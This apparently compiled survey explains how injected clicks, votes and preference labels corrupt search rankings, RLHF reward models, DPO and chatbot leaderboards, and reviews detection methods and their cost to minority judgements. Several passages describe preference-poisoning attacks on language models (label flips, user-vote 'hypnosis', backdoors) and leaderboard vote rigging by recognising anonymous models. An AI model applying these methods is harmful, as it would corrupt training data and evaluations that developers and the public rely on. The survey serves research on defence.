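# Injected feedback in learning-to-rank and preference-learning systems: vulnerability, detection and the cost to minority judgements

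## How do ranking and preference-learning systems use feedback, and what does it mean to inject it?

Ranking systems and preference-learning systems order items by fitting scores to people's choices. A search engine learns from the results its users click, an online shop from the products customers open and buy, a public leaderboard of language models from visitors' votes between two answers, and a chatbot from people's judgements of which of two replies is better. These people are often anonymous, and the operator rarely knows why they clicked or voted as they did.

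Injected feedback is any click, vote, rating or comparison that somebody submits to steer what the system learns, whatever they think of the items. A restaurant owner who rates her own restaurant fifty times from fifty accounts injects feedback even if she believes it is the best in town. Injected feedback is hard to remove because a false vote and an honest but unusual one can leave the same entry in the log.

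### Learning to rank from clicks

A search engine that learns to rank uses a function to score each candidate page for a query. The function combines features such as how well the page's words match the query, the page's age and the number of links to it. The engine then sorts the pages by score. Engineers can train the function on relevance grades from paid assessors, but these are expensive and go out of date. Clicks are free and plentiful, so the operator logs each list of results and the clicks on it, and adjusts the function until pages that people clicked score higher than pages they saw and passed over. The adjusted function produces the next lists, which draw new clicks.

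A click is only weak evidence of relevance, since people click the top result partly because it is at the top. Operators correct for this with a click model, a statistical model of how an item's position and relevance affect whether a user clicks it. They often also turn clicks into comparisons. If a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, the system records that the user preferred the third result to the first two.

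### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual rule for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score s and makes the chance that item A beats item B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The S-shaped function σ turns any difference in score into a probability of winning. With equal scores, each item wins half the time. With a gap of 1.1, the higher-scoring item wins about 75% of the time, and with a gap of 2.2, about 90%. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparisons therefore reveal only differences in score, not absolute levels.

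To fit the scores, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded results as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

and adds this up over all comparisons. Suppose A currently leads B by 1.1. A record in which A wins costs 0.29, and a record in which B wins costs 1.39. The force with which a record pushes the two scores equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite result, so the expected win pushes with a force of 0.25 and the upset with a force of 0.75. Records that contradict the current scores move them most, which is convenient for an attacker.

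The consensus is the scores or ranking fitted to the pooled judgements of all raters. A consensus conflict is a judgement that is improbable under the consensus, or a rater's whole pattern of such judgements.

### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

Developers of language models use the same loss on pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues describe three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people wrote. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the language model from exploiting the reward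 model's mistakes.

A leaderboard has one fitted score for each contestant, but a reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes each score from the answer's text. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. That number takes the place of s in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the formula and the logistic loss are otherwise unchanged. But each comparison now also shifts the scores of answers similar to the two being compared, so a false comparison affects those scores too.

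Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and takes the score from the language model itself. The score of an answer is

β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, and β is a constant that sets how large a change in probability counts as a given gap in score. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, write the whole objective as a logistic loss over recorded comparisons, plus a term that holds the parameters near their starting point. For the study of injection the consequence is that leaderboards, reward models and DPO share one basic mechanism, in which each comparison pushes one score up and another down.

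Some training has no opening for injected feedback. *Group relative policy optimization*, a reinforcement-learning method, can score a model's answers with a fixed rule, such as checking whether a sum is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats this set-up as essentially robust to poisoned preferences, because it uses no outside preference labels. The protection comes from the fixed rule, so it disappears if developers run the same method with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Fixed rules suit mathematics and code, but developers still need somebody's judgement to assess tone, helpfulness or the handling of a delicate request.

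### Ways to corrupt feedback

Research on attacks against preference data usually separates label flips from data injection, both of which Yang and colleagues define. In a label flip, the attacker reverses the recorded winner of comparisons already in the dataset. In data injection, the attacker adds new comparisons or ratings.

Flipping an existing vote changes the gap between two items' scores more than adding a new one, because a flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Suppose 100 people have compared A with B and 75 chose A. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of wins, log(75/25), or 1.1. If an attacker flips ten of A's wins, the count becomes 65 to 35 and the gap falls to 0.62. If the attacker instead adds ten wins for B, the count becomes 75 to 35 and the gap falls only to 0.76. Eliminating A's lead takes 25 flips or 50 additions. However, an attacker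 can flip votes only on pairs already in the data, but may be free to choose the pairs when injecting new votes.

An attacker can flip labels without breaking in and editing a stored file. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, list more ordinary routes: an attacker can sign up as a rater on a crowdwork site, bribe existing raters, or put malware on people's devices that answers in their name. Each route takes resources, so Wu and colleagues give their attacker a budget, which is the maximum number of labels it can reverse.

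An ordinary chatbot user controls less than this. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who, like any customer, can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The model writes the answers, so the attacker has to get it to produce the wanted answer some of the time and then reward that answer. Hillel and colleagues found that votes from a user with no special access could make a model assert invented facts. This matters because providers do retrain on such votes, and many people have assumed that other users' votes would outweigh those of any one user.

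An injected comparison can correctly identify the better answer. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that take both images and text, in which the attacker contributes pairs whose preferred answer really is the better one. The attacker alters the images in ways too small for a person to notice, so an inspector who rechecked every verdict would agree with all of them.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by using it. Grey-box attackers fall in between. A visitor who votes on a leaderboard is close to the black-box end. Researchers often assume the attacker has full knowledge to measure the worst case, so success rates measured this way are weak evidence of what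 such a visitor could do.

Attackers also have different goals. Wu and colleagues study promotion, which raises a chosen item, and demotion, which lowers one. A seller might promote a product or demote a rival's. NIST's classification adds the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. To use one, the attacker must be able to influence later inputs as well as the training data. The classification also covers attacks meant to make the system worse for everyone. A backdoor can stay hidden until somebody uses the trigger, whereas a promoted item is visible in the public ranking, at least to someone who looks for it.

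Sybil accounts, which are many accounts controlled by one party, can serve any of these aims. They let an attacker cast more votes: if a site allows each account one vote per pair, an attacker with a thousand accounts can cast a thousand votes per pair instead of one. They also create false agreement. If an operator trusts a vote more when other people have voted the same way, each of the attacker's votes makes the others look more trustworthy, and with enough accounts the attacker's opinion becomes the consensus. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker can create only so many accounts, or spend only so much on them.

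### Four sources of the same odd vote

Votes that go against the majority have at least four sources, and one example can illustrate them all. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two collections of comparisons in which several raters judged each pair. One pair consists of a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Suppose most raters prefer the long answer, and one rater, Dana, has a vote on record for the short one.

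Dana may have made a random error. She preferred the long answer but misread the screen or hit the wrong button, or she had no real preference and picked one. Asked again, she could well choose the long answer. Such slips are fairly common. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of scores from the PRISM dataset, each pair given by one person to near-identical exchanges. In 136 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Unbiased errors average out over many raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters of harmful content tended to be more lenient, so some of this noise is biased towards leniency.

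Or Dana may be a spammer, a rater who answers without considering the items, usually for money and without trying to help or harm any particular item. She is paid per task, so she clicks the right-hand answer every time, and the short answer happened to be on the right. If the operator swapped the two answers, she would vote for the long one.

In the third version, her vote is injected feedback. Either the company behind the model that wrote the short answer pays her to favour that model, or "Dana" is one of two hundred accounts the company runs. She votes for the model whenever she recognises its style, but judges all other pairs carefully.

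Finally, Dana may prefer short answers. She chose the short one last month and will choose it again next month, whichever side of the screen it appears on. Her preference is a minority judgement, meaning a sincere and stable judgement that most other raters do not share.

Showing Dana the pair again with the sides swapped would help expose the error and the spam. It would not separate the paid vote from the sincere one, because both are stable and depend on the content of the answers. An operator could check whether her other votes depend on the length of an answer or the model that wrote it, but that comparison can't distinguish these explanations if the company's model always writes short answers.

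Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref collection and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. A disagreement could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers identified these causes by reading a sample of pairs themselves, and nobody asked the raters again. We therefore know that most of these pairs contained something to disagree about, but not how many of the dissenters held a settled view.

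### Why preferences are harder to police than facts

An operator can do better with factual labels, because a question such as whether a photograph shows a dog has a true answer, even if nobody has written it down. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which dates from the 1970s. Several people label each item, and a statistical model estimates the true labels together with how often each person makes each kind of mistake. The method works because careful people tend to agree on the true label. The paper notes that an objective truth does not always exist, for instance in the evaluation of art. Wu and colleagues say there is no gold standard to compare preferences against.

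*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses two substitutes that operators use, which are test questions already answered by the system's designers and the rate at which raters agree with one another. Whether either is a fair test depends on the raters' role. If their job is to apply the designers' own standards to more cases than the designers have time for, a rater who keeps departing from those standards is doing the job badly. OpenAI took this view in its 2022 work on InstructGPT and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne argues that neither test fits if the raters are there to represent the public, because their differences are part of what the operator wants to learn. Anthropic, also in 2022, chose not to filter its workers by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

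A narrower check avoids some of this trouble. *GameLabel-10K* (2024), which collected mobile game players' judgements on pairs of images, included some pairs in which one image came from an entirely different prompt. Those pairs have a right answer, and the project scored its raters only on them. This catches people who click at random, but not a paid attacker who answers the obvious pairs correctly and casts false votes only on the target.

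The remaining obstacle is that many datasets hold only one judgement per pair. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared their own dataset with two well-known open ones that have one rater per prompt. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection (HH) has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM has 27,172. HH also does not record who made each judgement, so an outsider cannot group its judgements by rater to look for a pattern. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref but discarded three of the four judgements on each pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several judgements per pair, and had to discard most of the comparisons in one dataset because only one person had judged them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, calls collections that keep several raters' separate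 judgements "scarce".

None of these is a census, and the largest collections are unavailable because the companies that train the leading models do not publish them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF data often come from a mixture of paid work and consumer use, while professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Some datasets have more than the usual single judgement. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, HelpSteer2 has three to five, and the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

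When a pair has only one judgement, the operator has no majority to compare it with and can only check whether it fits a model trained on other pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH, which has one judgement per pair, are noise. The figure may fairly measure how much of the dataset is hard to fit, but without a second judgement on any prompt it cannot distinguish errors from differences in taste.

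A second opinion would be of limited help. In MultiPref, two screened experts judged each pair, and Jha found that they disagreed 50.1% of the time. An operator who treated every disagreement as a warning sign would have to investigate about half of the dataset.

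## How can fake clicks steer a search or product ranking?

Collections of paired answers often contain too few judgements to check one person's against another's. Search engines and online shops have plenty of clicks, but people can click only on what the system shows them. A wrong ranking therefore hides the results whose clicks could correct it. The attacks that need the fewest fake clicks rely on this, and defences try to keep a ranking from settling before enough honest clicks have come in.

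### Learning while people click

Online learning to rank means updating a ranking while people use it. Suppose a site has to pick ten of 529 pizza restaurants in Philadelphia. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses this test case, built from Yelp data. For each restaurant, the site estimates how likely a person who looks at it is to click. It shows a visitor the ten restaurants with the highest estimates, records the clicks, and updates the estimates for the restaurants the visitor saw. It then uses the new estimates to choose the next visitor's list.

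Each pass is a round, and T is the number of rounds. Researchers judge a learner by its regret, the number of clicks it loses over T rounds compared with always showing the best list. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner is still making mistakes at the end of the run.

A visitor who did not click an item may have disliked it or never looked at it, so the learner needs a click model to interpret the silence. In the position-based model, each position k has a fixed chance κ(k) that the visitor looks there, and each item a has a fixed chance μ(a) of attracting a click once somebody looks at it:

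P(click on a at position k) = κ(k) · μ(a)

One visitor can click several items under this model. In the cascade model, the visitor reads down from the top, clicks the first appealing item and stops. The chance of reaching position k is the chance that nothing above it appealed:

P(look at position k) = (1 − μ(item 1)) · (1 − μ(item 2)) · … · (1 − μ(item k − 1))

If the first two items have click chances of 0.5 and 0.4, only 30% of visitors reach the third. The learner treats a click on the fourth item as evidence that the visitor rejected the first three and liked the fourth. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* that the learner treats a fake click the same way, so the click lowers the averages of all the products above the one it promotes.

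A learner that always showed the items with the best averages could lose a good restaurant after an unlucky start. Many learners avoid this with the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average:

index(a) = clicks on a / views of a + √(c · log t / views of a)

Here t is the current round and c is a constant. With c = 1.5 at round 10,000, a restaurant with 10 clicks from 100 views has an index of 0.10 + 0.37 = 0.47, while one with 100 clicks from 1,000 views has 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. The learner shows the restaurant with fewer views first, and the bonus shrinks as views accumulate.

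### Why an early error can last

The UCB rule corrects overestimates far better than underestimates. If fake clicks inflate a poor product's average, the learner shows the product, honest visitors ignore it and the average falls. If fake visitors make a good product look bad, the learner stops showing it, so honest visitors can't click it. Its bonus grows while it is hidden, but only in proportion to the square root of log t.

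Golrezaei and colleagues use an example with two products to prove that a small number of fake users can be enough to steer a ranking. Everyone who sees the first product clicks it, half of those who see the second click it, and nobody looks below the top position. Fake users arrive first and lower the better product's average before they promote the other one. The worse product can then stay on top for the rest of the run. The number of fake users grows only with the square of log T, where T is the number of visitors, and is about 760 for a million visitors in this example. The example is a worst case, because only fake users arrive at the start and honest visitors never see the second position.

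### Altering real people's clicks

Some studies give the attacker more power than a click farm has. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, assume an attacker who sees each list and the real clicks on it, and can change those clicks before the learner receives them. The attacker erases enough clicks on competing items to keep their average clicks below a cautious estimate of the target item's average.

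Earlier attacks targeted simpler learners that accept rewards of any size, so an attacker who needed to lower a competitor's reward by 0.3 could subtract exactly 0.3. With clicks, the attacker must either erase a whole click, which is a larger change than necessary, or leave it, which may let the competitor back into the list. Sometimes the calculation calls for removing more than one click, which is impossible in a single round. In that case, Zuo and colleagues have the attacker use the last threshold it was able to meet, and they prove that this always gives a valid change. The cascade model also assumes that a visitor who skips one item reads on. An attacker who erases a click may therefore have to add one further down so that the record still looks like the behaviour of a single visitor.

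In this literature, an attack succeeds if the target appears in T − o(T) of T rounds and the attacker alters only o(T) clicks, where o(T) is any quantity whose share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows. So in a long enough run, the target appears almost all the time, although the attacker has altered almost none of the clicks. In the results of Zuo and colleagues, the number of altered clicks grows with log T, which rises by only 40% when T goes from 100,000 to ten million. But the definition describes a limit, so meeting it does not show that an attack is practical on a small site or in a ranking's first week.

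Zuo and colleagues tested the attack on a position-based UCB learner over 100,000 rounds, first with 16 artificial items in lists of eight, then with 100 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, in lists of ten. A simpler attack, which erased clicks on every item except the target and a few others chosen at random, promoted the target about as well. The first attack altered 50% fewer clicks than the simpler one on the artificial data and 40% fewer on the films. Erasing clicks on every item except the target failed to promote it, even though the number of erased clicks kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

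### Genuine clicks on a false page

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the results page instead of faking clicks. Malware in a visitor's browser could replace good results with dull items. When the visitor ignores the dull items, the learner records a rejection of the good results it had selected. Every click in the log is still a real person's sincere response, so a search for suspicious users would find only people whose browsers had been compromised. The attack works against any learner whose share of wrong lists shrinks to zero, under any of the usual click models.

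The same paper also studies a click attack on BatchRank and TopRank, two learners that divide items into better and worse groups as evidence comes in. These learners work under more click models than UCB learners do, but they do not normally revisit a division. The attacker controls the clicks for a short opening period and stops once the learner has put the target item in a group of its own. For BatchRank, the paper bounds this period at 16 · L · log T rounds, where L is the number of items and T is the total number of rounds. With 50 items, that is about 9,200 rounds in a run of 100,000 (9%), or about 12,900 in a run of ten million (0.13%).

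Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on 50 artificial items in lists of five and averaged ten runs. The click attack put the target first in almost every round. The page attack also succeeded but could be much slower. Under the position-based model, it needed about 60,000 rounds before BatchRank converged on the target, compared with about 500 for TopRank.

### Groups of ordinary users

Neither 2023 study examines what people could do if they controlled only their own clicks. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) study a group that cannot see anyone else's clicks. As in Golrezaei and colleagues' example, the group acts only at the start, first holding down all the averages and then raising those of its chosen items. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that manipulating a number of rounds proportional to log T is enough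 for the attack to succeed against UCB learners under both click models.

In the MovieLens test, with ten films and lists of three, the attackers had to control 11,265 of 500,000 rounds under the cascade model and 12,811 under the position-based model, both below 3%. When attackers with the same budget clicked only on the targets, the cascade learner recovered after they stopped. This supports the earlier point about overestimates.

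The test overstates the attack's strength in two ways. The group supplies all the feedback in the opening period, while on a working site honest visitors would be clicking too. The test also uses only ten films. The length of the first phase is proportional to the number of items, so with 500 films and everything else unchanged, the attack would take longer than the whole experiment.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues present their method partly as a tool for collective action that ordinary people could use to promote worthwhile content that few others click. These clicks are still injected feedback, and a campaign for neglected documentaries looks the same in the log as a seller's click farm.

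### Learning more slowly on purpose

Golrezaei and colleagues propose two learners that can withstand a bounded number of fake users without identifying them. The first, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), requires the platform to assume a maximum number of fake users, F. FAR compares products in pairs instead of ranking them by their indexes, and it places A above B permanently only when a pessimistic estimate for A exceeds an optimistic estimate for B. Each estimate includes the usual statistical margin plus F/n, where n is the number of times visitors have seen the product. F/n is added because F fake visitors can move an average over n views by at most that amount. While a pair remains unsettled, FAR favours the product with less feedback, so a product that fake users have pushed down continues to reach honest visitors.

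This caution can make the platform much slower to learn which product is better. Suppose it allows for 20,000 fake users, and two products have true click rates of 0.10 and 0.12. The two extra margins add up to 40,000/n, which exceeds the gap of 0.02 until each product has had two million views. The wait is just as long if there are no fake users, because the margin depends on the number the platform allows for. In the meantime, many visitors see the worse product first. The expected loss in clicks per visit is small when the products are this close, but it adds up over so many visits.

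The second learner, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), does not require F as an input. It runs about log₂(T) copies of the ranking process and picks one at random for each visitor. The first copy gets roughly half of the visitors, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If 20,000 fake users arrive, the tenth copy would receive about 20 of them on average. The rarely used copies learn slowly but from cleaner data, so FORC passes the orderings they establish to the busier copies. If this produces a contradiction in a busy copy, such as A above B and B above A, FORC discards that copy. FORC also passes feedback from the busier copies to the slower ones at a reduced weight, which speeds up their learning.

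Golrezaei and colleagues simulated ten products and two million visitors, who looked only at the top four positions. About 20,000 were fake users, who came mostly at the beginning and promoted the sixth- and seventh-best products. Over 100 runs, the UCB learner settled on a list containing those two products and kept losing clicks. FORC and FAR (with its extra margin set to half the theoretical value) both reached the right order, and FORC lost fewer clicks even though it was given less information. In the early rounds, though, UCB did better than either. All the reported runs included fake users, so they do not directly measure how much the defences would harm a site without them.

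In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Xie, Wang and Chen (2025) present one learner for a known amount of corruption and another, CascadeRAC, for an unknown amount. Without an attack, the learners' regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Under attack, it rises in proportion to the corruption. However, Ghaffari and colleagues found that CascadeRAC was consistently the worst of the learners they compared when all the clicks were honest. They attribute this to the learner overestimating corruption.

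Ghaffari and colleagues designed their own learner, M²UCB-V, to avoid that penalty. It splits the records for an item into random blocks, checks whether most viewers in each block clicked, averages those yes-or-no results, and uses a formula to convert the average back into a click rate. Fake clicks affect the result only in blocks where they change the majority. The learner also runs versions of itself tuned to different amounts of corruption and drops those that perform worse than the others.

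The tests used the 529 restaurants, 500 MovieLens films and 500 artists from the music site LastFM, with lists of ten items over 40,000 rounds. An adversary reversed every observed click from the start, for up to 25% of the rounds. M²UCB-V was among the best learners without corruption. It was the best on restaurants and films at every corruption level from 5% to 25%. On artists, it was the best up to 15%, but CascadeRAC was slightly better at 20% and above. FTRL did very well without corruption but was the worst learner above 5%.

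These experiments are better evidence than the accompanying theorem. The theorem's allowance for corruption is proportional to the number of items times the number of corrupted rounds. With 529 restaurants and 2,000 corrupted rounds, that allows for over a million lost clicks, but the learner could lose at most 40,000 in the whole run. The experiments are also limited, because the click rates came from star ratings and the adversary reversed clicks indiscriminately instead of promoting a chosen item.

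Taking majorities may also disadvantage items that appeal to few people, even when nobody has classed their admirers as fake. In a block of 11 views, an item with a 10% click rate wins a majority about three times in 10,000, and an item with a 5% rate about six times in a million. The result is "no" for both in nearly every block, so the learner would need an enormous number of blocks to tell them apart. Ghaffari and colleagues' error bound includes a factor that grows in this situation. An ordinary average separates the two items after a few hundred views.

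### Rankings trained without pooling the clicks

Some organisations cannot pool their search logs. For example, hospitals may want a shared tool for finding patients with a rare condition but be forbidden to exchange records. They can instead use federated learning to rank, in which each participant trains a copy of the ranking function on its own clicks and sends only the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can distort the shared ranking by clicking on the wrong documents or sending false parameters directly.

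Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, tested the effect of fake clicks on four standard search datasets, with one to four malicious participants out of ten. The simulated honest users ranged from perfect ones, who never clicked an irrelevant document, to casual ones, who clicked irrelevant documents 40% of the time. The malicious participants clicked mainly on irrelevant documents. Two of them were enough to do significant damage when honest clicks were noisy, but the attack needed more malicious participants when honest clicks were perfect.

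All four defences compare participants with one another. Krum keeps only the model closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such models. The trimmed mean discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value. Krum generally helped against false clicks when at least two of the ten participants were malicious, but with only one it usually did more harm than good. Attackers who tailored false parameters to the defence could still get past it.

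Wang and Zuccon also ran the defences with no attacker present, and found that Krum and the median made search results worse than plain averaging did. These rules leave out information from honest participants, and earlier research found that the loss is greatest when participants' data differ. A hospital with unusual patients is likely to send unusual parameters, so a rule that looks for outliers may discard information the other participants lack. Wang and Zuccon suggest switching on such defences only during an attack, if attacks can be reliably detected.

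Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) also remove the server in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, so users' computers exchange models directly. In a network of 100 computers, 20 malicious ones cut the quality of honest users' rankings from 0.42 to 0.09 after 30,000 searches. These scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how close the top ten results are to the ideal order.

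Their defence, RankGuard, tests whether an incoming model explains the user's own past clicks better than the user's current model does, after correcting for position, rather than whether it agrees with the other incoming models. A statistical test over past searches sets the new model's weight when it is combined with the current one. Across four attacks and three models of user behaviour, RankGuard beat the alternatives in most settings.

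This should suit people with minority tastes better than an outlier rule, since a model that the majority likes gains little weight for a minority user if it predicts that user's clicks badly. The test has less data for a new user with few past searches. Gregoriadis and colleagues studied only attacks that degrade the whole ranking. A model that ranks one product too high but most things well might still improve on the user's current model and so pass. They leave it to separate defences to stop Sybil attacks on the way computers find one another.

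### Bought clicks and reviews

All of these experiments used simulated clicks, and none attacked a working shop or search engine. Evidence from real markets is more about the trade in fake feedback than its effect. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* report on click farms and a 2019 BuzzFeed report that some Amazon sellers paid "black hat" companies $10,000 a month to reach top positions. Such fees suggest that sellers expect results, but they don't show whether clicks raised a product's position or how many clicks it took. Sellers can also use fake orders and fake reviews, which Golrezaei and colleagues identify as separate channels and leave out of their model.

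Ghaffari and colleagues tested up to 25% corruption and conclude that this went beyond typical conditions. They cite Yelp's filter, which flagged about 16% of reviews as fake, and Amazon's 2023 figures, which imply about 250 million fake ratings out of an estimated 2.5 billion, or 10%. The comparison is weak, partly because these figures cover reviews and ratings rather than clicks. A filter's count also includes honest reviews flagged by mistake and misses fakes that got through, and any fakes the company removed before they reached the ranking could not have influenced it. Both figures are averages over whole sites, but a seller can target one new product, where a few dozen purchased clicks may be most of the learner's feedback.

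## How few fake votes move a leaderboard built on pairwise comparisons?

Fake clicks can do lasting harm to a shop's ranking because the shop stops showing the products they push down. A leaderboard of language models normally keeps showing its low-ranked models, so they still receive honest votes. The leaderboard is vulnerable because it fits all the scores together, so a vote on one pair of models can change the rank of a third.

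The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which was renamed Arena on 28 January 2026, according to the chatbot vendor Botnation. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to the data used to fit a Bradley–Terry model. By June 2026 visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena. A high rank brings a developer publicity, users and funding, so some may want to manipulate the ranking.

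### Lifting a model without voting for it

Suppose A has beaten C in 60 of 100 votes, B has beaten C in 62 of 100, and A and B have never been compared directly. Their ranking then depends only on their records against C. If C's score is set at zero, the best-fitting score is log(60/40) = 0.405 for A and log(62/38) = 0.490 for B, so B is first. Somebody who wants A to win now casts four fake votes for C over B. A receives no new votes and its score stays the same, but B's record becomes 62 wins and 42 losses, and its score falls to log(62/42) = 0.389, which puts A first.

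Fake votes for A over C would also work, but the attacker would need six of them. B usually beats C, so a vote for C over B is more surprising than another vote for A over C and moves the scores more. Three votes for A over B would be enough, but the attacker can't choose the pairs, and a leaderboard with more than a hundred models seldom pairs A with B.

### Recognising an anonymous model

To vote this way, an attacker has to know which models wrote the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well the site's anonymity protects against this. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to identify a target model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing.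 This is easier than most authorship identification because the attacker writes the prompt and can collect each model's answers to it beforehand.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted for a target model whenever it seemed to be present and otherwise abstained. They added these votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The fifth-placed model needed 322 votes to rise one place and 3,127 to reach first. For the models in second, third and fourth place, rising one place took between 696 and 1,236 votes. The last of the 129 models rose one place with 126 votes and four places with 381. It was easier to move partly because it had only 2,443 real votes, compared with 47,703 for the fifth-placed model.

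The attacker must also go through many battles (the site's word for a prompt with two answers) in which the target doesn't appear. With 129 models, each one appears in about one battle in 65. The 3,127 votes that moved the fifth-placed model to first place required 206,000 battles, and even the 126 votes at the bottom of the leaderboard required about 10,000.

The vote counts are probably too low. The simulation assumed that the classifier wrongly reports the target in 5% of the battles where it is absent. Since the target is absent from nearly all battles, false detections would outnumber correct ones by about three to one. Yet the published counts match the number of times the target would have appeared, which suggests they leave out the votes cast by mistake.

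### Voting in every battle

An attacker who abstains from most battles wastes most of the effort. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who votes in those battles too, which works the same way as the four votes against B. The attacker works out which result in each battle would most help the target catch the model one place above it, and votes for that result. One version of the attack needs the full record of past votes, while another needs only the scores on the public leaderboard.

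Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. In the test most favourable to the attacker, the attacker knew the name of every model and took part in 20,000 new battles, with each model equally likely to appear. Voting only in battles that included the target raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. When they excluded the target from the new battles, voting in every battle still raised it by five or six places.

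These figures look much larger than those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues, mainly because the two teams count differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only battles that include the target, which would be about 300 of the 20,000. The abstract of Min and colleagues' paper mentions "hundreds" of votes, but the main tests use 20,000.

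Voting in every battle also beat voting only on the target under harder conditions. When the attacker could identify the models in only half of the battles, voting in every battle still raised the target by four to six places, while voting only on the target raised it by at most three. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by one place or less. In a smaller test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models with a trained classifier. Voting in every battle gained about five places on average when the attacker used past votes and about three when it used public scores. Voting only on the target gained fewer than two, even with perfect identification.

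Min and colleagues also collected a small number of answers from the live site, without voting on them, to test their classifier. It recognised at least 22 of every 30 answers from each of three models. This part of the attack has therefore worked on a real leaderboard, but the gains in rank are less certain to carry over, especially near the top, because the targets in the large tests started at around 92nd place.

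### The Borda count

Voting theorists have long known about these weaknesses, because the Bradley–Terry model behaves much like an old election rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Each point is thus a head-to-head win on that voter's ballot. If every pair of models has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, which is the Borda order. On a working leaderboard some pairs meet far more often than others, so the match is only approximate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) takes the general result from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people with differing preferences implicitly combines those preferences by the Borda count.

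Under the Borda count, the winner can depend on which other candidates are running. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A, so B wins by 55 points to 45. A's supporters then enter C, a slightly worse copy of A. The 45 voters who prefer A rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. A now gets 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145 points, while B gets 55 × 2 = 110. A wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

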